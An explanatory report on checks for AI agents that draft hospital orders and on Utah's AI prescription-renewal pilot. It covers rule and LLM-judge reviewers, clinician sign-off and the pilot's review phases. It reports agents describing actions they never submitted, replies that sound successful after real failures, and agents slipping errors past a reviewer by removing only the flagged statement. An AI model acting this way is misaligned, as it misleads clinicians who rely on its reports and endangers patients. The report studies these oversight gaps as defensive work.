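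Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such software, present a high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, but they do not report how many of the blocked runs were correct. The two rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. An agent in a live system could respond to the block and continue, so the rules might cause less disruption than the recordings suggest. But a hospital that measured only blocked calls could judge a system safe even if it placed no orders.

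### Errors that agents make on their own

Injected errors are simpler than real ones. Each of Ghafouri's faulty runs had exactly one error, in a short task on one simulated record, and a script produced nearly all the correct medication orders. Real agents can make several related mistakes in a row, and their final answers may be wrong in ways that no script would produce.

Automatic judges may miss real errors more often than injected ones. Mohammadi had a judge review 13 support-desk runs in which a language model agent had failed by stopping too early, and the judge flagged six. When Mohammadi injected early stops into correct runs, the same judge flagged 44 of 50. The seven real failures it missed all ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had solved the problem.

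The checker flagged 25% of Ghafouri's 1,260 unmodified runs. Its most common findings included missing blood tests, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. The benchmark's grader had accepted 587 of the runs, and the checker flagged nine of those. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify this. Ghafouri did not report how well the judges did on unmodified runs.

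#### Newer agents, reviewed before each write

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on the errors of newer agents in October 2026. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, wrote entries for invented radiology patients, recording, for example, whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. The software reviewed each entry before saving it. If a reviewer blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise it up to twice. The study included 546 runs with each set of reviewers.

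| Reviewers | Runs with a serious error in the record | Entries or other actions blocked | Blocks that prevented an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions and format checks | 19.4% | 0 | – |
| The same, plus 11 rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| The same, plus an LLM judge | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

As in Ghafouri's test, rules and a judge together did better than rules alone. But the combination prevented only about a third of serious errors, far short of 97%. The reduction from rules alone was small enough to be due to chance.

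The difference probably comes from the kind of error. The errors Ghafouri injected contradicted the record, the request or a written rule, so a careful comparison could reveal most of them. In nearly half of their cases, Eminovic and colleagues put a misleading statement into one of the documents, such as the wrong side of the body in an outside letter. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these runs, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote cited it as their source. A judge that checks such a statement against its source will find that they agree. In the potassium example, a transfer letter might give a level of 2.8 when the hospital's own result is 3.6. An order for 70 mEq would then match the letter, and a judge would need a way to determine which source is reliable.

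About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. They did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, because the agents could revise and resubmit. But in one run the reviewers blocked MiniMax M3's correct summary four times, and it never reached the record. If the same happened to a drug order, the patient would not get the drug. In 24% of the runs with a justified block, a serious error still got through, in some cases because the agent removed only the statement the reviewer had objected to and resubmitted the rest.

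Agents made no fewer serious errors when a stronger model judged their actions. Eminovic and colleagues replaced the original judge, Gemma-4-31B, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. The new judge blocked about half as many actions, and a similar share of its blocks were justified. With only two agents and one run per case, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. A stronger judge's medical knowledge might also matter more for drug orders than for the German documentation entries in this experiment.

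The choice of agent made a larger difference than the reviewers did. With only the basic checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left a serious error in the record in 7.3% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%.

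## Clinician confirmation before an order is released

On 26 December 2017, a 75-year-old woman at Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked for something to calm her before a scan. A physician ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. A nurse instead gave her vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. Her heart stopped, and she died the next day.

Federal inspectors investigated the hospital in late 2018 after a complaint. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan* (2018) contains their findings and the hospital's reply. The main events they examined took less than an hour.

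| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 pm | The order for Versed reaches the dispensing cabinet, a locked cabinet that releases drugs to nurses |
| 2:49 pm | A pharmacist verifies the order |
| 2:59 pm | The nurse takes vecuronium from the cabinet, using the override function |
| 3:29 pm | Staff call the emergency team |

The override function lets nurses take a drug in an emergency before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. The nurse told inspectors that Versed did not appear under the patient's name, although the cabinet's records show it was available there. While talking to a trainee, the nurse then switched to override, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. The cabinet searched generic names by default, so the list did not include the brand name Versed.

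A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". The drug was also a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. According to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, the nurse turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but did not read the drug's name on the front. The radiology department did not yet have bar-code scanners, so no software compared the vial with the order.

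### How the error compares with an agent's

The search resembles an agent's selection error because the right drug was missing from the list and the nurse chose a plausible entry instead of stopping. Some of the models that Tzanis and Klontzas tested did the same when no available function could serve a request. Lin and colleagues also found that models are more likely to choose options near the top of a long list. A hospital can reduce both kinds of error by listing brand and generic names together and providing a way to report that the right option is missing.

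At Vanderbilt, the physician and the pharmacist handled the order correctly, and the mistake came afterwards. A bar-code scan would probably have caught it, because the patient had no order for vecuronium. If an agent had ordered vecuronium, the vial would have matched the order and passed the scan. Catching the error would then have depended on the clinician who signed the order, the pharmacist or the nurse noticing that the drug made no sense for an anxious patient.

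The nurse could also look at the vial, whereas a clinician reviewing an agent's draft order sees only what the screen shows. However, a hospital can deny an agent all overrides, which it can't do for nurses in an emergency. After the death, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list but left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on it because a delay in getting rocuronium could also kill a patient. Requiring a signature on every order involves the same trade-off between preventing errors and delaying urgent drugs.

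### How often clinicians override alerts

Researchers have measured many times how often clinicians override warnings when entering orders. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%.

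Many overrides are sensible, for example when a clinician already knows about an interaction and is monitoring the patient. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues covered, and only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes. The override rate therefore doesn't measure harm. But clinicians do dismiss most of these alerts, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing false ones can become a habit that leads clinicians to miss true ones.

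*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). Acceptance, as calculated from the paper's figures, was 96% when the patient had not had such a drug before but only 40% when the patient had. A drug the patient has already taken probably looks safe. Clinicians might also approve an agent's draft order with little scrutiny if it continues an existing drug, even at the wrong dose.

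#### Reminders, warnings and hard stops

The effect of an alert also depends on what the clinician has to do to get past it. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a year of prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's rule-based software flagged 123,914 of about 2.56 million prescriptions.

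| Level of alert | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The three levels covered different problems, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference. Doctors withdrew 68% of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. Still, a reminder that required no action from the doctor had almost no effect. A hospital that displays "potassium dose is high" beside an agent's draft and leaves the sign button active should expect a similar result.

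The same hospital's records suggest that doctors had been signing prescriptions they would have withdrawn if someone had questioned the dose. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the software's dosing rule for a nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the spray's dose, but in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors withdrew 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason. Some may have changed the dose only to clear the flag. But unless prescribing changed suddenly that spring, doctors had previously signed thousands of these prescriptions without objection.

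### Orders for the wrong patient

A clinician who orders a drug for the wrong patient often notices within minutes, cancels the order and enters it again for the right one. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, used this pattern to count such mistakes. They checked 223 instances of the pattern and confirmed 170 as wrong-patient orders. With the same method, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

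According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, there were 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 orders, and one in six clinicians placed at least one. Voluntary reports had suggested that the average hospital had nine a year.

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could continue. The control group saw neither check.

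Clicking to confirm the patient's identity reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing the patient's initials and age reduced them by 40%. At the 2009 rate, clicking would still leave about 4,400 of the 5,246 wrong-patient orders, and typing would leave about 3,150. A clinician can click without reading, but has to know who the patient is to type the initials and age. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar check that reduced wrong-patient orders by 35% over eight weeks.

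Showing the patient's photograph may reduce wrong-patient orders without taking extra time. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) studied 2.6 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed a photograph. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of such errors with photographs at a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways.

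#### Interruptions

*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with clinicians soon after these errors. The interviews attributed 80.6% of the errors to interruptions and 10.6% to clicking the next name on a list, which researchers once thought caused most of them.

After being interrupted by a phone call, a doctor may return to the wrong open chart and type "replace her potassium". If the application takes the patient's identity from that chart, the agent may produce a well-justified order for the wrong patient. Asking the doctor to type the patient's initials would give them a chance to notice the mistake.

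Spector and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 12.1 million orders in which limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time did not reduce wrong-patient orders, compared with allowing up to four. US federal guidance from 2016 recommended the one-record limit.

### What pharmacists catch

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors six pharmacists found in 40 written cases from 16 specialties. The cases contained 91 errors, such as unsuitable doses and dangerous interactions. Working alone, the pharmacists found 46% of the errors on average, and about half of the problems they raised did not match a known error.

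The cases were difficult, with a median of 13 medication orders per patient, and four of the six pharmacists had two to five years of experience. On a ward, a pharmacist can also phone the prescriber or ask a colleague. The result is so a poor estimate of how many errors pharmacists catch in daily work, but it shows that trained reviewers can miss more than half of the errors in a complicated chart.

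Pharmacists review less when they are short of time. At the Shanghai hospital, when a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning, the prescription could go to a pharmacist, but only if one was online. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged prescriptions. If the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, the software released the prescription, which happened in 21% of these reviews. Pharmacists objected 220 times. Doctors rejected 60 of the objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead.

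An agent's draft order could go through a similar process, in which a clinician signs it and a pharmacist's name is recorded, but neither checks it much.

### Pharmacists working with a model

Ong and colleagues also had the pharmacists review cases with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much older than the best models of December 2026. On average, the pharmacists found 46% of errors alone and 61% with the model. The differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with six participants. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists with the model found 66%, about one and a half times as many as pharmacists alone, and the model alone found 52%.

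The pharmacists found 43% of dosing errors with the model's help, compared with 52% without it. Ong and colleagues compare this result with Yu and colleagues' finding that inaccurate AI predictions worsened radiologists' performance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion or to stop looking once it reports no problem, could explain both results.

The fall in dosing errors that Ong and colleagues found could also be due to chance. They did not deliberately give the pharmacists bad advice, so they could not measure how often pharmacists followed a wrong suggestion. A direct test would give clinicians some correct and some faulty drafts and compare them with clinicians who had no drafts. The faulty drafts should include wrong doses, because the wrong doses an agent writes may look ordinary.

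A better model would make fewer mistakes for clinicians to catch, but might also give them less reason to check. A doctor who has signed 200 correct draft potassium orders in a row will probably not recalculate the dose in the next one.

### What a signature adds

The best argument for confirmation is that clinicians know things about the patient that aren't in the chart. A doctor may know that the patient is vomiting and can't keep tablets down, or that a colleague took the blood sample from the arm with the drip. The doctor may also have just decided to stop the drug that was lowering the patient's potassium. No dosing rule covers these situations, and an LLM judge that reads only the chart will find nothing wrong with the order.

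A signature makes a named person responsible for the order, but this is useful only if that person can check the order and change it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) defines a level of autonomy called "human-confirmed execution", in which software prepares an order and a person authorises it before release. The authorisation has to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. One click that signs 20 drafts would not meet this standard, nor would a signature from a doctor who could not see the patient's blood test results.

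The volume of orders makes this standard hard to meet. The health system that Spector and colleagues studied handled 5.46 million medication orders in 2018, or about 15,000 a day. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take 125 hours of clinicians' time every day. Confirming drafts could still save time overall if reading a draft is faster than entering an order, but clinicians can most easily read faster by skipping details.

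Clinicians may also find errors harder to notice when they confirm an order than when they enter one. Adelman and colleagues could count wrong-patient orders because clinicians recognised that they had entered something they didn't intend. A doctor who asks an agent to "replace her potassium" may never work out a dose, so 40 mEq will look as reasonable as 70. But people can also catch mistakes in someone else's work that the writer would overlook. Counts of orders that clinicians typed themselves can't show which effect is larger.

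### A confirmation screen for the potassium order

These results suggest what the screen should show. In this invented example, the patient already has a potassium order for today, and the hospital limits oral potassium to 100 mEq per day.

```
PATIENT       S1234567, woman, 67, ward 4B        [photograph]
REQUEST       "Check her potassium and replace it if low"
NEW ORDER     Potassium chloride by mouth, 70 mEq, once
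BASED ON      Potassium 2.8 mEq/L, sample taken today 06:40
              Previous result: 3.1 mEq/L, yesterday
              Laboratory comments: none
CALCULATION   (3.5 − 2.8) / 0.1 × 10 = 70 mEq
ASSUMED       "Once": the request gave no frequency
CURRENT       Potassium chloride by mouth, 40 mEq, due 12:00
IF SIGNED     110 mEq today, above the limit of 100 mEq
```

The confirmation screen shows the drug's name, form and route instead of its code. It should accept and display both brand and generic names. At Vanderbilt, a search by one kind of name did not show the drug the physician had ordered.

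The screen should show the blood result's time as well as its value, so that a doctor can see at once if the agent has used yesterday's result. Any comment about a damaged sample should appear beside the value. The application should fetch these details directly from the record, because the agent may misreport them. If the agent reports 2.8 when the record contains 3.6, a screen that repeats the agent's summary will make the mistake look well supported.

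The last two lines show how the order affects what the patient is already due to receive. Here the application should disable the sign button until the doctor cancels the old order, changes the new one or records why the patient needs both. A message alone would probably work as poorly as the reminders in Shanghai. But if the hospital blocks too many orders this way, doctors will learn to type any reason the application accepts.

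Showing the agent's assumptions separately helps the doctor focus on the values that most need checking. For example, the doctor may have specified the drug and the patient, while the agent assumed a frequency of "once". Highlighting every field would make that assumption harder to spot.

Typing the patient's initials and age would give more protection than a click but take longer. A hospital could require it for dangerous drugs, such as potassium infusions, and rely on the photograph for the rest. Rejecting or editing a draft should take no more effort than signing it, since a tired doctor will tend to choose whatever is quickest.

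A clinician's signature should apply only to the version of the order on the screen at signing. If the agent changes the dose afterwards, or a new potassium result arrives before the pharmacy releases the drug, the application should require a new signature. Otherwise a doctor could authorise a 70 mEq dose and later find a different order in the record.

A hospital would need to test a screen like this before relying on it. The hospital could plant known errors in draft orders on a training system, have clinicians review the drafts at a normal pace, and count how many errors they catch. Most of the drafts should be correct, because clinicians who expect frequent errors will read more carefully than they would on a ward.

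### Missed errors per 1,000 orders

Spector and colleagues' figures indicate roughly how often clinicians themselves get an order wrong. The table counts medication orders from 2018 that a clinician cancelled within 30 minutes and then re-entered with one change.

| What changed | Orders | Per 1,000 medication orders |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 20,153 | 3.7 |
| Frequency | 12,353 | 2.3 |
| Route | 5,556 | 1.0 |
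| Patient | 5,764 | 1.1 |

Together these come to about 8 per 1,000. The true error rate could be higher or lower. Some of the changes did not correct errors, because a clinician may switch to an equally good dose or respond to a new blood test, and the count leaves out every mistake that the clinician didn't notice.

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 medication orders and 10 are wrong. Suppose also that the signing clinician catches 40% of the errors and the pharmacist catches 46% of the rest.

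1. The clinician catches 4 errors and signs the other 6.
2. The pharmacist catches 46% of those 6, or about 2.8.
3. About 3.2 wrong orders per 1,000 reach the nurse.

With 5.46 million orders a year, that would be about 17,700 wrong orders. The 46% comes from Ong and colleagues' difficult cases. The 40% is close to the effect of typing a patient's details, which is weak evidence of how well clinicians catch a wrong dose. The next table shows the results with other values for both assumptions.

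| Clinician catches | Wrong orders signed | Left if pharmacist catches 46% | Left if pharmacist catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The calculation assumes that the pharmacist is as likely to catch an error the clinician missed as any other error. But the errors a clinician misses will tend to be plausible ones, which pharmacists also find hard to catch, so more errors could remain than calculated. A pharmacist who sees the clinician's signature may also assume that the clinician has already checked the dose.

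Halving the agent's error rate would halve every figure in the table if clinicians kept reading as carefully as before. But if they read the better agent's orders less carefully and caught 20% of errors instead of 80%, they would sign 4 wrong orders per 1,000, up from 2 with the original agent.

We can't tell from these figures whether an agent whose orders a clinician confirms is safer than a clinician who enters orders by hand. To compare them, we would need the number of errors left after each method, but the counts of cancelled orders include only errors that clinicians found.

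### Hospital products and what to measure

Vendors are moving from software that writes clinical notes to software that carries out tasks. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) reported in October that the company Heidi had made this move with a new product. *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Oracle Health added billing codes, chart review and dictation to its Clinical AI Agent in August.

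Epic, a leading EHR vendor, has a new AI tool for outpatient visits that draws on patients' records. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported in August that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to use it. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that Epic was exploring agents for routine visits by October. These developments show where vendors are heading, but not whether a product can draft a medication order accurately.

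A hospital considering a product that drafts orders should ask how often clinicians change the drafts and which fields they change. If clinicians sign 98% of drafts unchanged, the drafts may be very good, or the clinicians may not be reading them. To tell the difference, the hospital could have a pharmacist with plenty of time review a random sample of signed drafts against the full chart.

Counts of cancelled and re-entered orders are another useful measure, but the usual method could miss an agent's mistakes, depending on how the EHR records the agent's drafts. The searches that Spector and colleagues describe exclude computer-generated orders and count a correction only when the same clinician placed and cancelled the original order. To avoid missing them, a hospital can mark each order that an agent drafted and count those orders separately, including the ones that a different doctor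 or a pharmacist cancels.

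## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Since January 2026, Doctronic, a health technology company, has used AI to renew prescriptions for people in Utah. The state has approved the service, which is designed to eventually work without a clinician signing each renewal. Hospitals can require such a signature on every order an agent drafts. Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials set aside certain rules for a limited period so that a company can test an AI product.

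The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. It eventually allows Doctronic's software to send a renewal to a pharmacy before a clinician reviews it. But seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

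### What the software can renew

Under the agreement, a renewal goes through these steps.

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the label or bottle of the current medicine.
2. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches the patient's.
3. It searches Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a physician.
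4. It asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription or refers the case to a physician.

The software cannot start a drug or change a treatment, so it has far less to fill in than an agent with a general ordering function.

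| Value | Agent with a general ordering function | Doctronic's software |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Any patient in the record | The person who passed the identity check |
| Drug | Any drug code | The drug on the label, if it is on a list of about 190 |
| Dose, route and frequency | Whatever the model writes | The same as in the existing prescription |
| Supply | Any quantity | 30, 60 or 90 days |

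The software could still misread a photograph, though the Surescripts search gives it a second source for the dose. Beyond that, it mainly has to decide whether the patient should keep taking the drug. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's blood pressure tablets last month because her kidneys were failing. She still has the bottle, and the pharmacy record still lists the prescription. A renewal would have the right patient, drug and dose but would be an unneeded order.

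The drug list is supposed to reduce this risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug for which doctors commonly check blood tests. Potassium is not on the list, but several drugs that change a patient's potassium level are, including furosemide and chlorthalidone, which lower it, and lisinopril and losartan, which can raise it. The memorandum proposes requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone within 30 days of the first refill.

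It also proposes stricter rules for three drugs that reduce clotting: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Before each refill, the software would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and would send the case to a physician if any answer was yes. Current laboratory results would have to be on file before the refill was released. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, would be removed from the list. The slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, prepared for a discussion with the state's medical licensing board, report that one drug was removed but do not name it.

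### Three phases of review

In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals. Otherwise, a physician is involved only when the software's rules require it or when a patient or pharmacist asks.

Accounts differ on how long each phase lasts. The signed agreement sets phase one at the first 250 patients and phase two at the next 1,000, and does not mention drug classes. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the same rule, followed by 1,000 later reviews. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health, so a per-class rule would require at least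 2,250 reviews before release instead of 250.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no numerical threshold for moving between phases. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials promise that phase two will not begin until Doctronic demonstrates "consistent safety" in phase one, which leaves the threshold to their judgement.

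### Most requests ended without a renewal

Doctronic reported to the state that it had received 2,317 refill requests from January to September 2026. Its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, so at most 26% ended in a renewal by the AI. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, which the radio station KUER published on 22 October and Nonalgorithmic summarised in November.

Nonalgorithmic gives no reason for the rest, and the AI's referrals to physicians explain only part of the gap. A state data sheet on the first five months shows that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a physician. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* lists complications and the need for new laboratory work among the reasons for referral. At a 72% rate, the AI would have recommended renewal for about 1,670 of the 2,317 requests,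 nearly three times the number it completed.

The 72% probably covers only requests that reached a decision. If so, and if nearly all the recommended renewals went through, 600 completed renewals would correspond to about 830 decisions. The other 1,500 or so requests would have ended earlier. The agreement's steps suggest that a request could end early if the patient fails the identity check, the photograph is unreadable, the drug is not on the list, or the patient gives up. The totals don't show which of these was most common, or how many of the patients got their medicine another way.

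The answer affects how to judge the pilot, because a refusal to renew an unlisted drug means the limits worked, while a patient who gives up at the identity check and runs out of tablets has lost the benefit the service was supposed to provide.

### What 97% agreement measures

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Both are the company's own figures. The 97% matches a figure in the state's data sheet, which Fierce Healthcare describes in enough detail to show how it arises. For every 100 renewals the AI recommended:

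1. A first physician agreed with 91 and asked for more information about 9.
2. A second physician looked at those 9 and accepted about 6 of them.
3. In the remaining 3, neither physician accepted the renewal on the information available.

The 97% figure is the share of recommendations that at least one of two physicians accepted. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second physician might also have objected to some of the 91 recommendations the first accepted. The state's slides give a fairer comparison, reporting that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

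The 97% also leaves out the cases the AI referred to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Counting both kinds of decision, and only the first physician's opinion, the AI and the physician agreed in about 85% of cases:

```
0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85
```

An unnecessary referral is a safer mistake than a wrong approval. But Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Reducing unnecessary referrals this way may also eliminate some necessary ones, so the figures from phase one would no longer describe the software in use.

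A more basic limitation is that physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the software and the physician would both miss it and count as agreeing. The Utah agreement also has an LLM judge review every patient interaction, but a judge reading the same conversation would miss the ulcer too. A more informative test would give physicians the full chart for a random sample of renewals and count how often they changed their minds.

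Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported an even higher figure at the launch, quoting a state spokesperson as saying that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. This is probably the 99.2% in Doctronic's proposal to the state, which comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The study measured whether treatment plans aligned, which is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable. Both of Doctronic's co-founders were among its authors.

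#### No adverse events

With fewer than 600 completed renewals, a record of no adverse events can't rule out a fairly serious rate of harm, even if Doctronic learned of every injury. If 1 renewal in 200 harmed a patient, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 600 renewals.

The company probably would not learn of every injury. The agreement requires it to report adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the service that renewed the blood thinner. Physicians were also checking renewals before release, so the record reflects the work of the software and a physician together and is weak evidence of what would happen in phase three.

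The state's data include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI, according to Nonalgorithmic. Thirteen is about 3% of 430, so these may be mostly the cases outside the 97%. Some of the objections may have been mild. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described the reported disagreements as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", based on ratings from Doctronic.

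A small rejection rate matters more once physicians stop checking renewals before release. Suppose the software released 10,000 renewals in phase three, and two physicians would have rejected 3% of them, or 300. A later review of a 5–10% sample would include about 15 to 30 of those 300, and by then the patients would probably have the drug.

The state has begun an independent review, using 10 volunteer clinicians. Until it reports, the evidence consists mainly of judgements by Doctronic's own physicians.

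### The dispute over what a renewal is for

Supporters cite access and cost. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. A renewal costs $4, compared with $39 for a company video visit. The state's May memorandum cites estimates that link patients' failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending.

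Those totals cover every reason for missing a medicine, including side effects, price and forgetfulness, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who can't afford the drug. It is not yet clear how much the pilot helps. In its three-month update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotal reports of benefits, such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

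Critics object that renewing a prescription also gives a clinician the chance to notice that something has changed. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and recommended suspending it immediately. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's medical history has changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, added that laboratory work may be overdue or a new drug may interact with the old one.

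Officials declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer in April, but it justifies only phase one, and the board's objection is strongest for the later phases.

Their better argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board describes. The May memorandum points out that covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval. If the realistic alternative is a clinician's hurried approval, software that asks eight sets of questions could be an improvement.

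The same memorandum acknowledges that these comparisons are limited, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. A patient's history also matters most in long-term treatment, since a drug can become unsuitable as the kidneys weaken or blood pressure falls. A pharmacy record shows that someone collected the tablets, but it doesn't include the blood test result that should have led a doctor to stop the drug.

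Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They found nothing in public materials to show that the software can read laboratory results or physicians' notes.

Utah considered requiring patients to give Doctronic access to their full health record or attend a free video appointment. It rejected this because 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and some of them are the people the service is meant to reach. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their record or book the free appointment, and document the reason if a patient refuses both. This protects access to renewals, but a patient who refuses both can still get one based on the pharmacy record and their own answers.

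Each side could be right about the comparison it makes. To settle the matter, a study would need to follow similar patients who renewed the same drugs through Doctronic and through ordinary clinics, and count both missed doses and harmful renewals.

### The pilot on a scale of autonomy

Liu and Liu propose five levels of autonomy for clinical AI, from A0 to A4. They assign a level to each task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. The table applies their levels to the potassium order and to Utah's AI prescription renewals.

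| Level | Potassium order | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Software displays the latest result, 2.8 mEq/L | Software explains what a drug is for |
| A1, advisory decision support | Software recommends 70 mEq, and a doctor enters the order | Software refers a request to a physician with its findings |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | An agent drafts the order, and a doctor signs it | Phase one |
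| A3, bounded delegated action | An agent places the order itself under a fixed protocol | Phases two and three |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | An agent keeps adjusting the treatment as results change | Outside the agreement, which forbids changes to treatment |

A2 differs from A3 in that a person authorises each case at the time. Phase two belongs at A3 because physicians review every renewal only after its release. Their review can still improve the software, and sometimes they can reach a patient in time.

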